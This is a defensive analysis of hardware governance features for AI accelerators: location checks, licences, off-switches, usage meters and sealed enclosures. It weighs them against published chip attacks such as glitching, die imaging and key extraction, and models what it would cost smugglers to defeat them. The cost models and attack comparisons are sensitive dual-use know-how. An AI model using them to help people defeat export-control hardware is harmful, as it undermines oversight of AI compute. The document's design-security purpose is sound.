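Raspberry Pi also made the RP2350 much easier to attack by publishing its boot code and, with Hextree, designing a test board that gave entrants easy access to the chip's power and clock. The maker of an AI accelerator is unlikely to offer attackers the same help, so the work could take much longer on a closed design than the week or two IOActive estimates.

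Many of the other targets were old. NetSPI warns in its guide to home methods that modern chips with smaller or more complex features often need more precise opening techniques.

Unreported failures matter much less for a shared key than for a per-device key. Suppose 20 groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of extracting a shared key. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, and that group can give the key to everyone else. Someone who wants the key from one particular chip has only a 10 per cent chance, and a failed attempt may destroy it.

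### The capability floor by task

Designers should assume that one patient person can repeat the home-lab results below, and that anyone with a few tens of thousands of dollars can pay for most of the hired-lab ones. The process nodes given are the finest in the cases described so far, and other published work may have reached finer ones.

Feature size limits photography and direct reading much more than it limits glitching, because an attacker can disturb a circuit without being able to see it. The 40 nm figure for glitching is the node of the contest chip and isn't evidence that the method stops working at smaller nodes.

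| Task | Home lab | Hired lab | Neither, publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a die and its layers | 8 nm from behind (RTX 3090); 16 nm down to bare silicon (Raspberry Pi 5) | 3 nm, including transistor structures (GB10) | A complete set of wiring layers near 4 nm |
| Reading mask ROM | Node not published; light microscopes reach about 180 nm | 130 nm, with an SEM (AMD processor) | A ROM near 4 nm |
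| Extracting data from programmable memory | Locked programs from old microcontrollers; node not published | 40 nm antifuses, with two rows combined (RP2350) | The two rows separately at 40 nm; any antifuses at a finer node |
| Glitching a working chip to get its secret | 40 nm, with power or laser (RP2350) | 40 nm, with electromagnetic pulses (RP2350) | A secret from a 4 nm accelerator |
| Rebuilding a circuit | 700 to 800 nm, in part (Capcom DL-1525) | Some chip-level work at 22 nm or finer, in four papers | A secret circuit near 4 nm |

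## What governance features on AI accelerators depend on

Most of the governance features proposed for AI accelerators combine a key, a counter, a circuit that checks something, and sometimes a sealed enclosure. Some of these parts have to stay secret. Others can be public, but the feature fails if the chip's owner can change them.

Aarne and colleagues set out the basic idea in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A co-processor on each chip would hold a signed certificate, and the chip would slow down or stop unless a regulator kept renewing its authorisation. A RAND report of the same year, by Kulp and colleagues, looked at what Nvidia's H100 could already support. Ansari draws on both in a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, published in April 2026, and grades how ready each one is:

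- **Currently deployable:** production systems or functional prototypes exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

Where the literature disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious grade.

### Secret keys and public keys

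A chip that has to prove something, such as its identity or location, signs a message with a private key that must be stored on the chip. Anyone who copies that key can pose as the chip from any computer. A chip that needs a licence only has to check a signature made elsewhere, so it holds the public key while the licence issuer keeps the private key. Like the key in a boot ROM that checks new software, the public key doesn't need to be secret, but an attacker who replaces it with their own can issue the chip unlimited licences.

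Mask ROM is a good place for a public key because the chip's owner can't rewrite it, but the issuer can't rewrite it either. If the issuer's private key leaked, every chip with the matching public key would accept forged licences for as long as it was in use, unless the designer had built in a spare key.

An attacker can also leave the key alone and interfere with the circuit that checks the signature, the counter that records how much use is left, or the wire that carries the result.

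The table lists the main proposals. Brass and Aarne studied location checks, and Petrie wrote *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a separate processor in a sealed enclosure.

| Feature | Proposed by | Must stay secret | Must stay unaltered | Physical place | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
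| Location verification | Brass and Aarne | Chip's signing key | Code that answers the challenge | Fuses on the GPU | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance |
| Licences and off-switches | CNAS, RAND, Petrie | Nothing on the chip if it only checks signatures | Public key, counter, gated logic | Mask ROM and blocks across the die (Petrie) | Requires R&D |
| Usage metering | RAND, Petrie | Key that signs the reports | Counters and reports | Existing GPU counters, new blocks or a separate processor | Requires R&D |
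| Remote attestation | RAND, building on Nvidia's existing system | Device key | Start-up code and the certificate check | Fuses on the GPU | Near-term for commercial use; requires R&D against strong attackers |
| Guarantee processor | Petrie and Aarne | Device keys and stored data | Rules, sensors, link to the accelerator | On the die, on the board or in a replacement part, inside an enclosure | Requires R&D |

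### Location verification

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than

d = ct / 2

where t is the time the exchange takes and c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer.

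Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen servers would be enough to verify chips' locations, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Ansari regards a purpose-built network for faking locations on a large scale as a theoretical concern. But both assessments assume that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. With a copy of the key, an ordinary computer near the server could answer in the GPU's place while the GPU worked in another country.

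Internet equipment and indirect routes add delay, making the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the research centre CSET's figure of about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

Location checks mainly defend against smugglers and dishonest buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* sets a higher standard for all governance features, calling for protection against physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states.

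### Licences and off-switches

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each one controls a piece of logic that the chip can't do without. As Ansari describes it, a block works roughly like this:

1. A random number generator of about 70 transistors produces a new number, so that an old licence won't work again.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key in mask ROM and tops up its usage allowance.
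4. The allowance falls with each authorised computation. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the resulting faults make the chip useless.

Checking the signature takes about 9,000 gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors per block. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the total. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add glitch detectors and circuits that don't leak information through their timing or power use. The glitch detectors probably matter more, because a block that only checks signatures has no private key to leak. There is also room for larger blocks, since tripling their size would still use only 1.5 per cent of the transistors.

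The blocks have no common barrier around them, so the design relies on their number to resist the nation-state attacker in Petrie's threat model. Petrie lists threats including design flaws, reused licences, glitches, probing, ion beam editing and supply chain sabotage.

RAND described a milder version called offline licensing, in which a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have.

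A firmware update could add licensing to existing accelerators much sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. It would rely on secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware the manufacturer has signed, and on rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. These protections would work only if the owner couldn't change the manufacturer's public key or a stored version number. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that secure boot doesn't fully resist physical attacks.

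Ansari judges that remote disablement needs technical R&D and is politically speculative. Countries that import chips are unlikely to accept a foreign government being able to turn those chips off.

### Usage meters

The H100 already has counters for its arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. RAND proposed adding logic that would stop the chip when a counter reached a licensed maximum. This is the cheapest kind of meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest because the counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them.

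A usage meter needs an accurate counter, and it also needs a private key to sign its reports. The reading itself doesn't need to be secret. The meter also has to keep its total when the power goes off. Because the total counts up, losing it erases the record of use, whereas a chip that loses its licence allowance, which counts down, just needs a new licence.

Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features like this, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

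### Remote attestation

An accelerator that supports attestation can send a signed report of what it is and which firmware it runs. On the H100, this report relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture and that have to stay secret. A public certificate from Nvidia confirms that a key belongs to a genuine GPU. Each GPU has its own keys, so once someone notices that a key has been stolen, Nvidia can stop trusting that one GPU.

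Nvidia built this system for cloud computing, where customers want to keep their data private from other customers and from the company that runs the servers. RAND, as quoted by Ansari, says the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Makers of such systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, but the designer of a governance feature has to account for them.

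RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal would let a GPU communicate at high speed only with a preauthorised group of chips, making it harder to assemble a large training cluster in secret. The proposal works only if the owner cannot change the membership list or remove the speed limit. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, and warns that new training methods need much less communication between chips.

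### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne call their system flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator to check that its work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The processor uses its keys to sign its records and encrypt its messages to other accelerators. It would accept new rules only if enough of the designated parties approved them, so it would presumably also need public keys that nobody could replace to verify their approval.

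How much the enclosure must do depends on what it protects. Tamper evidence may be enough for an inspector who wants to check how someone used their chips, because a covert cheat who opens many enclosures risks being caught. Tamper evidence wouldn't stop an overt attacker, who doesn't mind being caught. To guarantee how the chips will be used in the future, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker reaches the keys or bypasses the rules. An earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues proposed doing this by wiping the secrets and blowing tiny fuses.

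The flexHEG processor could be built into the accelerator's die, which would make its signals hard to intercept. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they also considered parts that could be added to existing accelerators. The most promising was a replacement for the network card. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through it, so the processor wouldn't have to rely on the accelerator's reports. An added part might be easier for an attacker to disconnect. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator down.

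The enclosure also has to let heat out, allow repairs and rarely raise false alarms. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne thought developers would ordinarily tolerate 1 to 2 per cent of extra cost, and 5 per cent if regulations required it.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues listed a tamper-evident enclosure as the first of four development projects. They mentioned a prototype, but it measured power from outside the accelerator. They were confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible, but warned that early versions might have to compromise on security and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years. A year later, Ansari still placed flexHEG among mechanisms that require R&D.

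### What Nvidia's chips do in late 2026

Nvidia now sells accelerators with a partial form of location verification. Its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) reports that each data-centre GPU receives a certificate during manufacture, and that the program collects power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data using the GPU's credentials, and sends it to Nvidia for checking.

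An owner could alter the program on the server, so Nvidia can fully trust only what the GPU itself measures and signs. The software supports Hopper, the H100's generation, but TecnoAndroid reports that it uses cryptographic attestation only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia then required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

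On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia announced that all non-US neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) would have to install the system. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would also inspect customers' sites in person. Nvidia hadn't specified any penalties or, according to Voltgrid News, a start date.

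Fleet Intelligence can't turn a GPU off. Nvidia told Reuters "There is no kill switch," as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, and said that neither it nor anyone else could disable its GPUs remotely. Jacobs says this choice was meant to prevent fears of backdoors. Such fears could cost Nvidia sales. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator had already asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that Nvidia denied they could.

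### The law in early December 2026

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's main changes include new licence requirements for sending advanced chips to certain countries and to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies.

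The Chip Security Act deals more directly with features on the chips, but as of 3 December it was still a bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), and lawmakers were circulating revised wording (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One advocate estimated a chance as high as 65 per cent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (quoted in Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation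 to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

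The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Timed location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site are both options, but the text requires neither location tracking nor a kill switch. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits needn't be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. If Commerce chose audits alone, exporters could comply without adding a key, counter or sensor to the accelerator.

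## Which governance features would hold without a state attacker

Ansari sorts potential attackers of governance features into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting, and mostly look for flaws in software and firmware. Well-resourced non-state actors can also use voltage glitches, as well as side channels, which reveal secrets through a chip's power use or radio emissions. The third tier is nation states with specialised laboratories, and Ansari places decapping, microprobing, ion beam editing and full reverse engineering there.

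The public record doesn't support that last boundary. Hobbyists open chips in garages, Tarnovsky probed the wiring of a security chip with needles, IOActive read antifuses with an ion beam, and half of the team that recovered the MIFARE cipher belonged to a hackers' club. All of those chips were much simpler than an accelerator. There is also less evidence for editing a circuit with an ion beam than for taking pictures with one.

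Designers use this boundary to decide which attacks to leave out. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes an on-chip monitor that detects attempts to corrupt an AI model by flipping bits. The paper excludes microprobing on the grounds that it defeats all hardware without tamper resistance equally. That exclusion is reasonable for a monitor that protects a chip's owner, but not for a governance feature, which has to work even when the owner is the attacker.

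Ansari's point about scale is stronger. Probing or editing thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive, even for a state. But Petrie and Aarne note that compromising a single device may be enough to steal data, whereas escaping licences could mean modifying thousands or millions. The number of chips an attacker has to open is therefore a better guide to the danger than whether the attacker works for a government.

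### What each unlocked chip costs

Suppose an attacker spends F dollars developing a method and c dollars applying it to each chip, and ends up with n unlocked chips. If every chip has its own key, each unlocked chip costs

F/n + c

If the chips share a secret, the attacker extracts it once, and that extraction becomes part of F. Each unlocked chip then costs only

F/n

At the upper end of the earlier rental estimate, the RP2350 attack cost $29,200 to develop and $5,800 per target chip.

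| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip with separate keys | Cost per chip with a shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 8 | $9,450 | $4,375 |
| 1,000 | $5,829 | $35 |
| 10,000 | $5,803 | $3.50 |

If the chips share a secret, the attacker's cost per chip falls towards zero as the number of chips grows, but if each chip has its own key, it never falls below c.

These costs come from a 40 nm microcontroller, and attacking an accelerator would surely cost more. The table also counts every extraction as unlocking a working chip, but the RP2350 attack destroys the chip.

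### What an unlocked chip is worth

Nvidia's current accelerators have no lock, so there is no separate market for unlocked ones. The closest available price is what buyers in China pay for servers that US law bars from export there.

That price has risen quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* relays a Financial Times report from July 2025 that at least $1 billion of banned chips had reached China in about three months. At the time, sellers charged about 50 per cent more than the US price for a server with eight B200 GPUs. In April 2026, as a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply, a server with eight of the newer B300s cost about $1 million, according to the Reuters report in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

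The Financial Times later put the price slightly higher, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. By late 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were quoting the Washington Post $3 million or more (Tom's Hardware, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, gives a similar price in China but a much higher one in the United States.

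| Period | Price in China | US price | Difference per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | $420,000 to $490,000 | About a third less | More than $12,500 | Tom's Hardware |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | $56,000 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | About $1.1 million | About $400,000 | $88,000 | Thubron |
| Late 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | $300,000 to $363,000 | Tom's Hardware |
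| Late 2026 | About $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | $225,000 to $279,000 | Freedom Bunker |

Most of these prices come from traders, many of them anonymous. The price difference per GPU is an upper limit on what someone could spend on unlocking a chip, because it already has to cover the cost and risk of smuggling. Selling many unlocked chips would also lower the price.

Even so, the late-2026 figures leave room for an expensive attack. Suppose that developing a method for a modern accelerator costs 1,000 times as much as for the RP2350, or about $29 million, and that the work on each chip costs ten times as much, or $58,000. Both multipliers are guesses. If an unlocked GPU is worth an extra $225,000, the attacker breaks even after

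29,200,000 / (225,000 − 58,000) ≈ 175 chips

which is 22 servers. In 2025 the Financial Times estimated that one Chinese company had sold several hundred. At the July 2025 difference of about $12,500, the same attack would lose money on every chip.

The main threat in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a much richer opponent, a secret non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That is $100,000 per chip, so at late-2026 prices the project could make money if the market could absorb that many chips.

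Ruined chips would add to the bill. If a fraction p of attempts destroys a GPU worth V dollars, the cost per success rises from c to

(c + pV) / (1 − p)

With a laboratory cost (c) of $5,800 per attempt and a GPU value (V) of $100,000, losing one chip in ten raises the cost per success to about $17,600, and losing half raises it to $111,600. An unreliable method could therefore cost more in destroyed GPUs than in laboratory time.

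Most people who have published attacks on chips had far less to gain than a commercial attacker would. The RP2350 contest paid its four winners $80,000 in total, about a fifth of what one B300 costs in China. CAPS0ff spent years on arcade boards with donated money. A commercial attacker risks prosecution, which hobbyists mostly don't, but could pay skilled people to work on the problem full time. Smugglers have had little reason to do so yet, since they can already sell chips that need no unlocking. The lack of published attacks on accelerators is therefore even weaker evidence than usual that such attacks would fail.

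### A copied key doesn't free the chip

IOActive's attack gives the attacker a key but destroys the chip. This means p is 1 in the formula above, so an attacker can't get an unlocked GPU this way at any price.

A smuggler with a copy of a GPU's signing key could leave an ordinary computer behind to answer location checks while the GPU ran elsewhere. But reading the key with an ion beam would destroy the GPU, so the smuggler needs an attack that leaves the chip working, such as the glitches and laser pulses that won the other three RP2350 prizes.

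The same limit protects some designs that keep secrets on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that some security blocks could use secret 256-bit keys in antifuses instead of a public key, as insurance against quantum computers. If every block has a different key, someone who destroys a chip to read its keys can issue licences only for the blocks on that chip. But the issuer needs a copy of each key, so a thief who stole its list could unlock every chip without opening any of them.

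Another variant uses no cryptography. The issuer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must include 50 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who records monthly licences for five years would see about half the secret. They could then forge a licence, again without opening the chip, in around 2²⁵ guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second.

Destroying a chip is worthwhile for an attacker in two situations. If the chips share a secret, extracting it from one chip unlocks the rest. If the attacker wants someone else's data, the key from a single chip may be enough. The attacker could use a genuine GPU's key to pass off an ordinary computer as that GPU, persuade a customer to send it a confidential model, and keep the model, which could easily be worth more than the GPU.

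### Setting the features against the floor

In the table below, the first column of verdicts assumes that an attacker can read one chip's secrets by destroying it, which is cautious because nobody has publicly done this to a 4 nm die. The second column covers attacks that leave the chip running. "Holds" means that the attacker gains nothing useful, and "untested" means that nobody has publicly tried the attack on an accelerator.

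| Feature | One chip read and destroyed | Working chip disturbed or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature with a secret shared across a model line | Fails | Fails if the attack reveals the secret |
| Location check with per-device keys | Holds | Untested |
| Licence checked by firmware | Holds | Untested; similar protections failed on the RP2350 |
| Off-switch blocks with a public key | Holds | Untested; no such chip exists |
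| Usage meter built on existing counters | Holds if signing keys differ | Likely to fail, because firmware can reach the counters |
| Attestation with per-device keys | Fails for that chip's identity until someone revokes it | Untested |
| Limits on networking between chips | Holds if keys differ | Untested; a few altered chips could be enough |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Holds if keys differ | Untested; similar enclosures have no public break |

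Firmware licences are the weakest of the licensing designs. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, accepts that without new hardware such a system would be open to physical attack, but argues that attackers might find it hard to modify thousands of chips reliably. He considers cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips the most important to stop. For example, if the manufacturer signs and releases flawed firmware, an owner who refuses later updates can exploit the flaw indefinitely without any physical work.

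Glitching one security block may not be difficult, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes using thousands of them. The blocks would check their licences at different, random times, so one well-timed pulse couldn't disable them all. This should work much better than a single check, but the protection would be weaker if all the blocks shared a design flaw, or if an attacker could bypass them by interfering with a circuit they all depend on. The design calls for an audit of the physical layout to ensure no computation can avoid the blocks.

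*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that a few compromised devices could defeat limits on networking by passing training results between groups of chips that are supposed to be separate. If 10 chips, altered at $5,800 each, connected 1,000 others, the work would add only $58 for each connected chip, plus the cost of development.

Location checks that estimate distance from typical internet delays have a weakness outside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that private fibre or satellite links might carry replies faster than typical internet connections and make a chip look closer than it is. A regulator could avoid this by relying only on the limit set by the speed of light, which an owner can't beat, though this would give a less precise location.

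Sealed enclosures have the best public record of resisting attack, although none of the evidence comes from accelerators. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, that had the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne thought nation states could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but couldn't estimate the cost per device. An accelerator's enclosure would also have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and every opening for air or coolant is a possible way in for an attacker.

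### The gap between 40 nm and 4 nm

There are reasons to doubt that the amateur results apply to AI accelerators. The RP2350's antifuses are 40 nm technology, the published ROM readings come from chips made with older technology, and nobody outside the industry has published a secret taken from a 4 nm die. *Embedded Off-Switches* notes that the features on chips below 7 nm are finer than most common ion beam machines can resolve. Modern dies also have more layers of wiring, which makes a small security circuit harder to find and reach.

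This is a strong objection to the idea that a hobbyist could read a key from an accelerator's main die. It applies much less to glitching, which doesn't require seeing the circuit. In 2025, academic researchers defeated the confidential-computing protections of recent server processors with equipment costing about $1,000 or less and without opening a chip.

The feature may not be on the main die either. According to the Nvidia document that Petrie quotes, a separate device called the CEC checks the H100's firmware before the GPU can start. The quoted passage doesn't give the CEC's process node, but a small security chip doesn't need the GPU's expensive process. Petrie and Aarne also suggest turning a server's management controller into a guarantee processor. The controller is easy to replace, already has access to information such as power use, and can be changed without slowing the accelerator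 down. If a part like this uses a 40 nm process, the published work becomes much more relevant.

How much an attacker gains by breaking the CEC depends on which checks the GPU runs itself. RAND's account of the H100 describes keys and a secure start-up process on the GPU, so defeating the CEC alone may not be enough to run altered firmware. If the GPU relied entirely on the CEC's checks, its own 4 nm manufacturing process would offer little protection.

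Designers still have good reasons to use a separate chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security is hardest when the same chip runs the AI work and verifies it, because stronger protection can mean delaying or redesigning the whole product. One hardware security expert told its researchers that it is hard to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. A dedicated chip avoids that conflict, and its designers can use more of its area for defences, but they shouldn't count on the accelerator's fine circuit features to protect it.

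The gap also narrows over time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reports that electron microscopes and ion beam machines are getting cheaper. It suggests that new generations of chips may force attackers to start again every two or three years, but scarcity keeps old chips useful for longer. In late 2026, one Shenzhen reseller was still recommending the five-year-old A100 to buyers who couldn't get a B300 (Freedom Bunker). A governance feature on a chip sold today may therefore have to withstand the tools of the early 2030s.

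### What owners have already done to Nvidia's cards

Nvidia has tried before to restrict what people do with its chips. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within a month of the first card's launch, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Later cards had a stronger limit. About a year after they came out, in May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that it said fully removed the limit on most cards.

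Neither of these required opening a chip. Miners had a strong financial motive and found a cheaper way around the mining limiter. Petrie thinks a licence would be simpler to build than the limiter, because it doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. The limiter's failure is therefore only modest evidence against licences, but it's a good reason to expect attackers to try the software first.

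In November 2023, according to reports cited by *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, assembly lines were converting Nvidia's consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. This takes far less precision than editing a circuit on a die, but it shows that people will do careful manual work on thousands of cards if it pays. If a governance feature sat in a removable part of the board, similar workshops might be able to remove it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests pairing components so that each works only with the parts it was paired with.

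Nvidia says it provides no service or support for smuggled accelerators, but Tom's Hardware infers from the number sold in China that buyers and sellers have found other ways to keep them running. If so, some people outside Nvidia already have practical experience with these boards, though repairing a board is much easier than extracting a key.

### What to require of a design

Chips shouldn't share secrets with one another. Signing keys are the obvious example, but encrypted firmware can also be a shared secret. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that derives a key from its physical structure and uses it to decrypt the accelerator's firmware. Breaking the enclosure destroys the key, but if every accelerator runs the same firmware, an attacker who obtains one unencrypted copy, perhaps from an employee, can use it on all of them.

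The issuer can limit the damage from its own mistakes by using different licence-signing keys for different batches of chips, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends. Anything fixed in silicon is very expensive to correct after sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

The design also has to remain secure after someone publishes it, which the MIFARE cipher did not. Petrie and Aarne note that hardware makers commonly rely on obscurity, and that little public information exists about how even the best-rated enclosures detect tampering. Hiding a circuit may delay attackers, but nobody outside the company can tell for how long. Raspberry Pi learned more by paying people to attack the RP2350. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., CNAS, 2024) proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the hardware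 security of current AI chips, and a contest like that would fill the largest gap in the public evidence.

Each chip needs its own private key, which the issuer must be able to revoke. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a serial number isn't enough because an attacker can fake one, and estimates that a secure chip identity would take one to three years to develop. Revoking a key stops a GPU from using it to pass as a trusted chip, but the GPU will keep working unless it regularly needs something from the issuer, such as a licence that depends on a recent location check.

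Quick revocation could make an otherwise profitable attack lose money. In April 2026, renting Nvidia hardware in China cost as much as 190,000 yuan a month (The Standard). If that was for a server with eight GPUs, the rent was about $3,400 a month per GPU. An attack costing $5,800 per chip would lose money if the issuer noticed within a month and the GPU then stopped working. If the GPU kept running, the rent would cover the cost of the attack before the end of the second month. Revocation does not stop a chip that someone has altered to ignore licences.

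Altered chips are a job for inspectors. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of cheating instead of trying to make it impossible. If an owner has altered a fraction f of their chips, an inspector who examines m of them at random has a chance of about

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

of finding at least one, provided the traces are always visible. If an owner has altered 100 out of 10,000 chips, inspecting 300 gives the inspector a 95 per cent chance. If the owner has altered only one, the chance is 3 per cent. Inspection therefore works well against people who alter many chips to escape licences, and badly against someone who opens a single chip to get a shared secret. That person could also report the chip as lost.

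Inspectors could use the same kinds of tools as attackers. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to check that nobody altered the design during manufacture. At 4 nm, this requires a professional laboratory. Even a good image can fail to show something as small as a key, as Huang found when he looked for hidden memory.

None of this would stop someone from tampering with a GPU that has already reached a country inspectors can't enter. The GPU's absence may expose the original buyer, and the issuer can refuse it new licences, but preventing the tampering would require a chip that disables itself. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that such chips were one to five years away.
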